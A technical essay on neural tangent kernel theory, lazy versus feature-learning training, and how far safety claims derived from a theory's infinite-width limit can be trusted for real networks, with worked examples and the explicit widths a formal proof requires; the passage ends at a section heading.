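# Neural tangent kernel theory, lazy training, and how far to trust safety claims built on a theory's limit

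## Wide neural networks, kernels and the two ways a network can train

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a training step on one input changes a neural network's output on another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that it stays constant during training if the hidden layers are infinitely wide. Training then reduces to kernel regression, a statistical method understood long before deep learning. The result depends on the network's internal features staying as they were at the start of training, but in most practical networks they change. Researchers still use the theory to make claims about real systems, including safety claims, so people who rely on those systems need a way to tell which claims hold for them.

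### Networks and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width.

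The parameters start as random numbers. A neuron in a wide layer adds up many random terms, so its sum grows with the width unless each weight shrinks. Practitioners therefore make the typical starting weight proportional to 1/√width, which keeps the sum about the same size at any width. A rule for how the initial weights, output scale and learning rate depend on width is called a parametrisation.

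Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. For numerical targets it is usually the average squared error. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the step. After many steps the network fits its training data, but the goal is generalisation, which means performing well on inputs that were not in that data. Generalisation was a puzzle when the kernel theory appeared because, as Jacot and colleagues noted, a reasonably large network can fit completely random labels, yet the same network does well on new examples when the labels are real.

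Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that anyone training a network can record every weight, activation and gradient. In their view, training is hard to understand because its equations, though known, are nonlinear and coupled, and the data that enter them are hard to describe simply.

### Kernel regression

An estate agent who prices a flat by comparing it with recent sales is doing something close to kernel regression. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Suppose two flats have sold, one for 400,000 and one for 350,000, and the kernel scores each flat at 1 against itself and the pair at 0.5 against each other. Kernel regression gives each sale a coefficient, chosen so that the method reproduces both known prices. Here the coefficients are 300,000 and 200,000:

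- first flat: 300,000 × 1 + 200,000 × 0.5 = 400,000
- second flat: 300,000 × 0.5 + 200,000 × 1 = 350,000

A new flat that scores 0.8 against the first and 0.6 against the second then gets an estimate of 240,000 + 120,000 = 360,000.

The sales determine the coefficients but not the kernel. If buyers in a city care mostly about street noise, but the kernel compares flats by floor area and gives noise very little weight, the method will keep treating a quiet flat and a noisy one of similar size as nearly identical. It can still learn how noise affects prices, but only from a great many sales.

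Equivalently, a kernel represents each input as a list of numbers, called its features, and scores two inputs by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results (an inner product). Kernel regression is ordinary linear regression on those features. The list can be infinitely long, but the features are fixed before any data is seen.

### Fixed features or changing ones

A feature is a quantity that a network's hidden neurons compute from the input. For example, one neuron in an image network might respond strongly to a vertical edge. The final layer takes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's features. An untrained network's features are random, but if there are enough of them, a suitable weighted sum can fit almost any training set.

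So a network can fit its data in two ways.

A wide network can train by making tiny changes to all its parameters at once. No neuron's response shifts noticeably, but the output depends on so many parameters that the small shifts add up to a large change. Jacot and colleagues observed this in very wide layers, where each activation changes less as width grows but the collective change stays significant. The network then behaves like its linearised version, the first-order Taylor approximation around its starting parameters, just as a short stretch of a curve is nearly its own tangent. The linearised network is a kernel method. Its features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of these features at two inputs. Theorists call this way of training the lazy regime.

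The network can instead change its features. Neurons that began with random responses come to pick out whatever in the input helps with the task, and the NTK changes with them. This is called feature learning, or the rich regime. It is like the estate agent revising their idea of what makes two flats alike as the sales come in. Researchers disagree somewhat on the exact definition of feature learning, but Simon and colleagues report general agreement that, at a minimum, the hidden activations for a given input must move away from their starting values.

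One experiment shows both regimes in the same network. Simon and colleagues, reproducing earlier work, trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons to imitate a target network with three hidden neurons. They changed only a multiplier on the output. With the multiplier at 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the target network uses. With it at 30, the weights hardly moved, though the loss still fell. Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to a material that springs back under a small force, with its internal structure intact, but deforms permanently under a large one.

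### How the kernel theory rose and lost ground

The link between wide neural networks and kernels is older than deep learning. In 1994 Radford Neal showed that the random function computed by a network with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer widens. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The network approaches one because its output is a sum of many independent random contributions, and by the central limit theorem such sums tend to a normal distribution. Every Gaussian process has a kernel, which gives the covariance between its values at any two inputs.

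Within a few years, Winther, in *Computing with Finite and Infinite Networks*, compared a Gaussian process with a finite network on data generated by a small two-layer network. The Gaussian process needed on the order of d^s examples to learn features of order s in an input with d dimensions. The finite network needed about as many examples as it had adjustable weights. With 100 input dimensions and third-order features, and ignoring constants, the Gaussian process would need about a million examples and a network with ten hidden neurons roughly a thousand.

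In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) extended Neal's argument to deep networks by letting the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another. They tested the resulting kernels on handwritten digits and small photographs, where the best Gaussian process often beat fully connected networks they had trained in the usual way. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved the limit for layers that all grow together, but cautioned that it implies the lack of a hierarchical representation.

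These results concerned networks at their random starting point, with training left out or replaced by exact Bayesian inference. The 2018 NTK paper raised hopes because it dealt with gradient descent itself. It described the kernel as central to describing how networks generalise. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), the main attraction is that mathematicians understand kernel methods much better than neural networks. If a wide network were a kernel method, decades of existing theory would apply to it.

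Later in 2018, *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, by Chizat and colleagues, showed that essentially any parametric model, neural or not, trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. Lazy training was therefore a poor candidate for explaining what is special about neural networks. Other theorists then found that infinitely wide networks do not have to train lazily. If the final layer is divided by the width, rather than by its square root as in the kernel theory, the weights move further to compensate and the network learns features.

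Simon and colleagues, including Jacot, now write that "the NTK infinite-width limit is not the right one to study", at least for anyone interested in feature learning. They add that estimates from linearised networks often overstate how much data a real network needs. Winther makes the same point, and it is a reason to attribute the early image results to their small, fully connected setting. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe a field that has moved from the lazy regime to the dynamics of feature learning. The kernel theory still applies in some settings. For instance, there is recent evidence that fine-tuning language models (further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data) happens close to the linear regime.

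### Three grades of support

Theoretical claims about neural networks vary widely in how well they are supported. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), labels proved theorems, proof sketches, empirical laws and open research programmes separately so that readers do not confuse them. Three grades are enough for judging a claim: a theorem, a derivation with uncontrolled approximations, and a pattern fitted to data.

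A limit theorem can be proven and still be of little help with a particular network, because it describes what happens as width grows without bound. Unless it also gives a rate, it does not bound the error at width 50. Matthews and colleagues measured that error by comparing networks with three hidden layers of 50 neurons each to the matching Gaussian processes on six small data sets. The predictions agreed closely on five of them. On the sixth, a set of yacht measurements, the predictions differed and the finite network's were better. Matthews and colleagues also found that deeper networks approach the limit more slowly, and theorists have since made the ratio of depth to width a standard variable in their finite-size corrections.

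A derivation with uncontrolled approximations includes a step whose error nobody has bounded, such as treating quantities as independent or normally distributed when they are only roughly so. The result may well be right. For example, the formula that gives a deep network's Gaussian-process kernel layer by layer was known before it was proved, as Matthews and colleagues recount. Cho and Saul published the correct recursion in 2009, but their argument was faulty because it fed the output of a feature map back into the same map, although the dimensions need not match. Physicists' approximations later gave an equivalent recursion, and the proof for layers growing together came only in 2018. Other derivations still lack a proof. Huang and Deng cite the early argument, borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, that bad local minima become exponentially rare in large networks. It assumes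 a kind of independence between variables that remains unverified for practical architectures.

A fitted regularity is a curve that describes measurements. The best-known examples are scaling laws, which describe how a network's loss on new data falls as a power of its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. They hold over wide ranges, and developers use them to plan training runs. But Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic settings, and without a mechanism, no one can tell where the loss will depart from the power law.

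A pattern fitted to networks similar to the one in question can be better evidence about it than a theorem about very different networks, so this is not a ranking of how much to believe a claim about a given system.

### When a claim arrives

A theory-based safety claim is a statement that a model will or will not do something harmful, supported by a derivation and not only by tests. Such claims are appealing because a derivation can cover every input, including the many that testers cannot try.

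A developer might fine-tune a chat model on customer-service transcripts and claim that this cannot make the model more willing to help with weapons. The argument would be that a training step on a transcript changes the answer to a weapons question in proportion to the NTK between the two. The developer computed the NTK before training, found it close to zero for every such pair, added up the effect over the whole run, and got a total below some threshold of concern. This argument is valid as long as the kernel stays fixed during training. If the run changes the model's features, the transcripts and the weapons questions may come to have more in common, and the total no longer bounds the change in the model's answers.

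This is a regime mismatch, where the theory is correct in the setting it was derived for but the system in question is outside that setting. Rechecking the algebra won't reveal the mismatch, because the algebra is correct. A reader of the claim has to find out which idealised network the derivation describes, what it assumes about width, parametrisation and training, and whether the real model is close enough to those assumptions where the argument depends on them. Some of this information is in the model's configuration, and some requires measurement.

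The step from infinite networks to real ones is less well supported than its frequent use suggests. Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations of infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet stated it precisely, let alone proved it. Even if it is true, it doesn't determine which infinite network a given model approximates. A very wide model can be close to a limit that learns features and far from the lazy one, so a developer can't justify a kernel argument by the model's size alone.

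## Deriving the kernel theory's predictions for a network

The developer who argued that customer-service transcripts could not change a model's answers about weapons relied on an equation that follows from the chain rule in a few lines. The equation is exact. The theory then makes its one large assumption, that the kernel in the equation stays constant during training, and every closed-form prediction depends on that assumption.

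### From parameters to an equation for the error

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ on an input x, and θ₀ for the starting values of the parameters. Near θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the network with its linearised version:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here g(x) is the gradient at θ₀, the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. The right-hand side is linear in the parameters, but it can still be a complicated function of x, because computing g(x) takes x through every layer.

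Now train the network on N inputs x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N. Let r_j = f(x_j) − y_j be the error on example j, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the parameters follow dθ/dt = −Σ_j r_j g(x_j), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Each example pushes the parameters along its own gradient, in proportion to its error. The chain rule then gives the effect on the output for any input x, whether or not x is in the training set:

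df(x)/dt = g(x) · dθ/dt = −Σ_j K(x, x_j) r_j, where K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

This K is the NTK. If the output on example j is too low, r_j is negative, and the output rises on every input that has a positive score with x_j. Since the labels stay put, the errors on the training inputs change at the same rate as the outputs:

dr/dt = −K r

Here r is the list of N errors and K is the N-by-N table of scores between training inputs. Some derivations, including the one by Jacot and colleagues, average the loss over the examples instead of summing it. Averaging slows training by a factor of N and changes nothing else.

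For the linearised network, K is constant because the gradients keep their values at θ₀. The equation is also exact for the real network, at any width, as long as K is the empirical NTK at the current moment of training. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) start from this fact in their study of image generators, *First Learn, Then Memorize*. But K depends on the parameters and the parameters move according to K, so in general nobody can solve the equation on paper.

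### Why a wide network's kernel settles and stays put

A network with a single hidden layer is enough to show the mechanism. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey*, use one with n hidden neurons and a single number as input:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ_i a_i φ(w_i x)

The weights a_i and w_i start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and φ is the activation function, with derivative φ′. Multiplying the gradients gives the kernel:

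K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ_i ( φ(w_i x) φ(w_i x′) + a_i² φ′(w_i x) φ′(w_i x′) x x′ )

This is an average of n independent and identically distributed terms, one per neuron. By the law of large numbers, it approaches a fixed expected value as n grows. Two very wide networks that share no weights therefore start with almost the same kernel.

When n is large, the kernel also stays nearly constant during training. Each weight is of order 1, and its gradient has a factor of 1/√n, so training changes it by an amount of order 1/√n. With 10,000 neurons, that is a change of roughly 1%. Every term in the average shifts by a similarly small amount, and so does K. The output still changes by an amount of order 1, because it adds up the effects of n weight changes, each of order 1/√n and multiplied by the 1/√n in front of the sum.

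Practitioners usually leave that factor out and start the output weights at size 1/√n instead. The network's initial function has the same distribution either way, but if the learning rate is unchanged, the updates to the output weights are much larger than the weights themselves, and the kernel grows in proportion to n. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that this usual form has the same constant-kernel limit if the learning rate shrinks as 1/n. Other choices, including a different output scale, lead to different limits.

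For deep networks, Jacot and colleagues build the limiting kernel layer by layer:

Θ(ℓ+1) = Θ(ℓ) × Σ′(ℓ+1) + Σ(ℓ+1)

Θ(ℓ) is the NTK of the network cut off at layer ℓ. Σ(ℓ+1) is the covariance of the random outputs at layer ℓ+1, which is the Gaussian-process kernel of an untrained network. Σ′(ℓ+1) is the corresponding average with the activation function replaced by its derivative. The last term comes from training the top layer's own weights, and the product is the contribution from the layers below. The resulting kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights.

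In their second theorem, they proved by induction on depth that this kernel stays constant through training. They treated everything below the top layer as a smaller network that receives its own training signal, and bounded the movement of the weights and activations by a quantity that shrinks as 1/√n. Lee and colleagues then proved that, if the learning rate is below a threshold, the gap between the outputs of the network and its linearised version also shrinks as 1/√n throughout training. How large n must be depends on the data and the depth.

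The kernel may change less during training than the proven bounds allow. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits and found that the change in K fell roughly as 1/n. Golikov and colleagues describe a derivation of the same rate, but it relies on a conjecture proved only in some cases. The kernel's random deviation from its limit at initialization is larger, of order 1/√n. This explains why Lee and colleagues predicted finite networks better with the empirical NTK at the start of training than with the infinite-width formula. Anyone who quotes a kernel in a claim should therefore specify whether it is the empirical or the infinite-width one.

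### Solving the equation

With K constant, dr/dt = −K r has the solution r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0). Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training inputs that K multiplies by a single number, its eigenvalue λ. Any initial error is a sum of these patterns, and each one shrinks independently by the factor e^(−λt).

For a new input x, let k(x) be the list of its scores against the training inputs. Putting the known r(t) into the equation for df(x)/dt and integrating gives the output at any time:

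f_t(x) = f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) r(0)

Here f₀ is the network's initial output, I is the identity matrix and ᵀ turns a column into a row. If all eigenvalues are positive, the exponential dies away. Writing f₀(X) for the initial outputs on the training inputs, so that r(0) = f₀(X) − y, the end state is:

f_∞(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y + ( f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ f₀(X) )

The first term is kernel regression. K⁻¹ y lists the coefficients that make the method reproduce every label, as in the example of the two flats. Training a very wide network to the end on squared loss amounts to kernel regression with the NTK, plus a term from the random starting function.

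The constant kernel also simplifies training under other losses, but less so. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, Lee and colleagues replace the error r with the gap between predicted and true probabilities. The resulting equation has no closed-form solution, so they solve it numerically. Under this loss, the outputs also keep growing late in training, and an early difference between a narrow network and its linearised version can become large.

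### Two training examples, worked by hand

Suppose two training inputs have labels 1 and 0, and the kernel matrix K has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 off it. The initial output is zero everywhere, so the initial errors are −1 and 0.

The eigenvector (1, 1) of K, where the two errors are equal, has eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The eigenvector (1, −1), where they are opposite, has eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The initial error is −½ times the sum of these two eigenvectors. By time 1, the equal-error component has shrunk to e^(−1.5) ≈ 22% of its initial size and the opposite-error component to e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%.

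A new input scores 0.8 against the first example and 0.6 against the second. The coefficients K⁻¹ y are 4/3 and −2/3, so the final prediction is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.6 × 2/3 = 2/3. The formula also gives every stage on the way:

| Time | Common pattern left | Opposite pattern left | Output on first example | Output on second example | Output on new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
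| 1 | 22% | 61% | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 8% | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

The second example's output starts out correct but temporarily rises to 0.19, because the two inputs are similar and the error on the first pulls both outputs up. The slower opposite pattern then separates them. A model can thus get worse on an input partway through training even when the theory guarantees a perfect fit at the end.

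Real training takes finite steps. A step with learning rate η multiplies each pattern by 1 − ηλ, so ten steps at η = 0.1 leave 20% and 60%, close to the continuous values. A pattern grows instead of shrinking if its ηλ exceeds 2.

### The initial output and the Gaussian process

Real networks do not start with outputs of zero. Suppose the same network had begun with random outputs of 0.4 and 0.2 on the two examples and 0.1 on the new input. The leftover term is the new input's initial output minus the value kernel regression would predict for it from the other two initial outputs. The weights in that prediction are K⁻¹ k(x) = (0.67, 0.27), so the prediction is 0.67 × 0.4 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.32. The leftover is 0.1 − 0.32 = −0.22, and the trained network outputs 0.45 instead of 0.67. On the training inputs the leftover is zero, so the fit is perfect whatever the starting function was.

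A second network with a different random start would land somewhere else. Since the outputs of an infinitely wide untrained network follow a Gaussian process, and the formula for f_t(x) only adds and rescales those outputs, the trained network's outputs are also normally distributed over random starts, at every moment of training. Their average is kernel regression, because the initial outputs average to zero. Their variance at the end of training is the variance of the leftover. With C for the covariance kernel of the untrained network and a for the weights K⁻¹ k(x), it is:

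C(x, x) − 2 aᵀ C(X, x) + aᵀ C(X, X) a

Lee and colleagues compared these formulas with 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, trained on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the predicted curves throughout training.

The spread generally isn't Bayesian uncertainty. Bayesian inference uses the same kernel for the prior over functions and for updating on the data. Gradient descent on all layers starts from functions with covariance C but updates them with the NTK, and Lee and colleagues found that the resulting distribution is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. If a network trains only its last layer, however, the NTK equals C and each trained network is an exact draw from the Bayesian posterior. In the worked example, if the new input's score against itself is 1, the variance would then be 1 − (0.67 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.6), or about 0.31.

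Averaging the predictions of many networks, or subtracting the initial function from the output, removes the term left over from random initialization. A developer who deploys a single network without either correction should expect its predictions to differ from those of kernel regression, even in the infinite-width limit.

### A kernel in closed form

For some activation functions the expectation in the kernel has an exact formula. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, give it for a two-layer ReLU network without constant terms (biases), f(x) = √(2/n) Σ_i a_i max(0, w_i · x). With u for the cosine of the angle between x and x′:

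K(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ ( u κ₀(u) + κ₁(u) )

κ₀(u) = (π − arccos u) / π

κ₁(u) = ( u (π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²) ) / π

The term u κ₀(u) comes from the first-layer weights. A ReLU neuron passes a gradient to its incoming weights only when it is active, and a randomly oriented neuron is active on both inputs with probability (π − arccos u) / 2π, which is half of κ₀. The term κ₁(u) comes from the output weights and measures how far the two inputs' random hidden activations overlap. For inputs of length 1 the formula gives these scores:

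| Angle between inputs | First-layer part | Output-layer part | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 60° | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 120° | −0.17 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For two inputs about 57.5 degrees apart, the score between them is half the score of each with itself, so the worked example could describe this network, with every score doubled and training twice as fast. Training on one input still changes the output for an input at right angles to it, because the score between them is 0.32. A deep ReLU network uses the same formulas, with each extra layer applying κ₀ and κ₁ again to the scores from the layer below.

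Bietti and Mairal also used the formula to study how sharply the predictions can vary with the input. For two nearby inputs of length 1, the distance between their NTK features can grow like the square root of the distance between the inputs, which is much larger than the distance itself when the inputs are close. The kernel for training only the output layer does not have this problem. They add that the function computed by a finite network lies outside the limiting kernel's space of functions, so a smoothness guarantee proved for the limit need not hold for the network. This matters for any claim that a derivation shows a network is robust to small changes in its input.

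### Spectral bias

In the worked example, the network learned what the two examples had in common before it learned how they differed. In general, the time to learn a pattern is proportional to 1/λ, so patterns with large eigenvalues come first. Jacot and colleagues computed the leading eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits with a network 10,000 neurons wide. The first was 0.0457, for a pattern that is nearly constant across images, and the second was 0.00108. The network therefore learns the average label about 42 times faster than the next pattern. They suggested this as a reason to stop training early, because patterns with small eigenvalues tend to be noisy.

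According to *Spectral methods* (2026), two groups independently found in experiments that networks fit the slowly varying part of a function, its low frequencies, well before the rapidly varying part, and theorists later traced this to the NTK for some architectures. This preference is called spectral bias. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that training separates along the kernel's eigenfunctions, each with a rate set by its eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, smoother functions are easier to learn.

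For inputs on a sphere in p dimensions, Bietti and Mairal show that the closed-form kernel's eigenvalue at a high frequency k falls as k^(−p). Doubling the frequency therefore makes learning 8 times slower in 3 dimensions and about 1,000 times slower in 10. Without biases, the eigenvalue is zero at every odd frequency from 3 upward, so in this limit the network cannot learn those components, however much data or training it gets. Adding biases can make these eigenvalues nonzero. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that the eigenvalues fall as a power of the frequency for ReLU but exponentially for smooth activations, which puts high frequencies practically out of reach in the kernel regime.

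Urfin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from corrupted training images. Training pairs each image with many different samples of noise. They found that this repetition splits the kernel's eigenvalues into a group of large ones, which carry the general features of the images, and a group of small ones, which carry the noise attached to particular training images. Learning the second group means memorising the training set. In the simplest case they solved, memorisation takes longer than learning the general features by a factor proportional to the number of images divided by their dimension. The solution assumes a constant kernel, but they also found the two groups in finite networks that learn features, where a penalty aimed at the small eigenvalues suppressed memorisation.

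Spectral bias attracted alignment researchers because it gives an exact meaning to the vague idea that networks are biased toward simple functions. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 post written for these researchers, starts from an agent trained to reach a coin that always sits at the end of the level. The training data fit both pursuing the coin and going to that location, so which one the agent learns depends on the network's built-in biases. The post explains how to compute those biases from the NTK, but concludes that this reveals "not too much" about alignment. The eigenfunctions in its example were sine waves, and the post had no way to use them to express a question such as whether a network is deceptive.

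### What follows without training the network

Given a training set and a kernel, the theory yields four kinds of prediction before anyone runs gradient descent:

- whether training will fit the data. It will if the smallest eigenvalue of K is positive, and the squared error then falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt) for that eigenvalue
- how fast each component of the target is learned
- the final function, including its value on inputs outside the training set
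- the expected error on new inputs

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue is positive for distinct inputs of equal length in networks with biases, if the activation function is not a polynomial. The expected test error is harder to derive because it averages over training sets. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020) derived it with techniques from statistical physics. According to *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025), several lines of work have since arrived at the same equations.

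The calculation uses the eigenvalues λ_i of the kernel over the whole distribution of inputs. First find the number ζ for which Σ_i λ_i / (λ_i + ζ) = N. Each term L_i = λ_i / (λ_i + ζ) lies between 0 and 1 and says how much of component i the network learns from N examples. Since the terms add up to N, N examples can teach at most N components completely. If v_i² is the size of component i in the target function and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels, then:

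expected test error ≈ E₀ × ( Σ_i (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ² ), where E₀ = N / (N − Σ_i L_i²)

Suppose a kernel has 100 equal eigenvalues and there are 50 examples. Every L_i is then 0.5 and E₀ is 50 / (50 − 25) = 2. Without noise, the error is 2 × 0.25 = half the total size of the target, and label noise counts double. When the eigenvalues differ, the components with large eigenvalues account for most of the total N. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) gives a rough version of the rule for suitable spectra, in which the remaining error is the part of the target beyond the first N components, so a kernel that is excellent for one task can be useless for another.

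This formula has weaker support than the convergence theorems because its derivation is exact only in an idealised limit. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that experiments agree with it closely even for modest N. But in that paper's own test, on short sequences that imitate examples in a language model's prompt, the measured error exceeded the prediction near the point where the method has just enough freedom to fit every example. The 2020 paper on task-model alignment found that trained networks with 4,000 hidden neurons departed from the predicted curve when there were few examples, and that averaging several networks reduced the gap. Part of that gap may have been the leftover from the random start.

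Golikov and colleagues wrote that inverting K takes time of order N³ for N examples. They considered the direct method practical up to about 10,000 examples and infeasible from about 100,000, where K has ten billion entries.

### Why the solution was new

A deep network's loss has many saddle points and can have poor local minima as a function of its parameters, so in principle gradient descent might stop before reaching the lowest loss. But squared loss is convex as a function of the network's outputs. The NTK lets theorists follow training in the space of outputs, where it reaches the global minimum in the infinite-width limit. Jacot and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, the training dynamics of deep networks had been an open problem until then. Earlier solutions covered deep networks without nonlinear activations, or networks with one hidden layer under a different scaling.

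The solution also seemed to apply to practical networks. Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network, an image architecture used in practice, with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 training images of a standard benchmark. The network's outputs, loss and accuracy closely tracked those of its linearised version. Lee and colleagues suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might operate in this regime, but warned that some layers of modern networks might not. Later work has supported the warning. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) write in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that practical networks often operate far from the limit. Halverson (2026) derives the same solution in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* but concludes that it cannot be the crux of deep learning.

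## Checking the conditions under which the theorems hold

Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another, the empirical NTK approaches the same limit at any fixed training time, so the limiting kernel stays constant during training. They assumed a fully connected network with a factor of 1/√width in front of each layer, independent normal starting weights, a twice-differentiable activation function and a smooth loss. This version of the theorem does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

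Some of those conditions were needed only for the method of proof. Golikov and colleagues describe how Greg Yang extended the result to a wide class of architectures, including transformers, and to activation functions that grow no faster than a polynomial. The extended result still has conditions on the width and the parametrisation. A reader should therefore list a theorem's conditions, check which ones the network in question doesn't meet, and find out for each one whether anyone has shown that the conclusion fails without it.

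Theorems about finite networks suit this exercise best, because they name a width.

### A theorem with its conditions written out

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The network has one hidden layer of n neurons:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i · x + b_i)

Training changes the weights a_i and w_i but not the biases b_i. Let λ₀ be a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix for the N training inputs. If n exceeds certain explicit thresholds, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start, training with infinitely small steps follows exactly one path, and at every time t the errors r on the training examples satisfy:

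‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^(−λ₀t/2)

A constant kernel would give a rate of e^(−2λ₀t). The proven rate is four times slower because the proof allows the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to fall to λ₀/4.

The table sets Zhu's assumptions beside common practice.

| Condition | Zhu assumes | Common practice |
|---|---|---|
| Width | n above two explicit thresholds | Hundreds to many thousands of neurons per layer |
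| Depth | One hidden layer | Dozens of layers |
| Parametrisation | Output divided by √n, biases frozen | Various scalings, all parameters trained |
| Loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy for classifiers and language models |
| Learning rate | Infinitely small steps on the whole training set | Finite steps on small batches, usually with Adam and weight decay |
| Training time | Any length | Any length |
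| Initialisation | Random neurons in identical pairs with output weights +1 and −1, so the initial output is zero | Unpaired random weights, or weights from an earlier training run |
| Activation | Bounded, with a bounded slope that changes smoothly, such as tanh | ReLU and its smooth but unbounded relatives |
| Data | Inputs of bounded length, λ₀ > 0 | Near-duplicates, and identical inputs with different labels |

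Zhu uses these assumptions to prove that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is large enough at the start of training, that the errors obey dr/dt = −K r, that the weights barely move, that the kernel therefore stays close to its starting value, and that the training path exists and is unique. In the version first submitted for review, Zhu assumed the bound on how far each neuron moves instead of proving it. A theorem that assumes this bound guarantees much less, because lazy training largely consists of neurons barely moving.

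The condition λ₀ > 0 remains an assumption, and Zhu gives a case where it fails. If every weight and bias starts at zero, the tanh kernel reduces to the inner products of the raw inputs, and its smallest eigenvalue is zero whenever there are more training points than input dimensions. For normally distributed weights, earlier theorems show that λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel.

The chat model that the developer fine-tunes on customer-service transcripts does not meet the initialisation condition, because weights produced by a long training run are not independent random draws. Even if the condition were met, the theorem would not support the safety claim, because it bounds the error on the training examples and the claim is about weapons questions that are not among them.

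### Where the 10¹⁵ neurons come from

Zhu's proof requires width to keep the starting kernel near its expected value (concentration) and to limit how much the kernel changes during training (drift).

The drift argument has to avoid circularity, because the kernel barely changes if the weights barely move, the weights barely move if the error decays quickly, and the error decays quickly if the kernel barely changes. Zhu avoids this by considering the first time the weights would leave a small region around their starting values. Until then the error decays exponentially, which limits how far the weights can have moved. If the network is wide enough, that distance is too short for the weights to leave the region, so they never do.

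The widths follow from Zhu's formulas. Take 16 inputs of length 1, labels of size 1, tanh and λ₀ = 0.05. Each neuron then moves by at most 3,840/√n. To keep the kernel close enough to its start, the proof requires

16 × 14 × (movement per neuron) < λ₀/4 = 0.0125

where 14 is a constant that depends on the activation function and the input length. No neuron may move by more than about 0.000056, so √n must exceed 69 million and n must exceed 4.7 × 10¹⁵.

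Zhu estimated λ₀ at 0.048 to 0.066 for ten random sets of 16 inputs in 8 dimensions. At these values, the concentration step requires about 1.8 to 2.7 × 10⁸ neurons and the drift condition 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵. With 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, the requirements rise to between 3.9 and 9.0 × 10⁸ and between 1.0 and 5.5 × 10¹⁶. The network must meet both, so the drift condition sets the required width. Even the smallest width that meets it implies more than 2 × 10¹⁶ trained weights to fit 16 examples.

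The drift width grows as N⁴/λ₀⁴ when the labels have a fixed typical size, so halving λ₀ multiplies it by 16. A quoted width is therefore only as reliable as the λ₀ used to compute it. Zhu's first submission reported λ₀ for a clipped version of ReLU, which the theorem does not cover. The values were 0.16 to 0.21 for one input set and 0.19 to 0.23 for the other. The tanh values are about a third as large, which alone increases the drift width roughly a hundredfold.

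### Two gaps that the formal proof exposed

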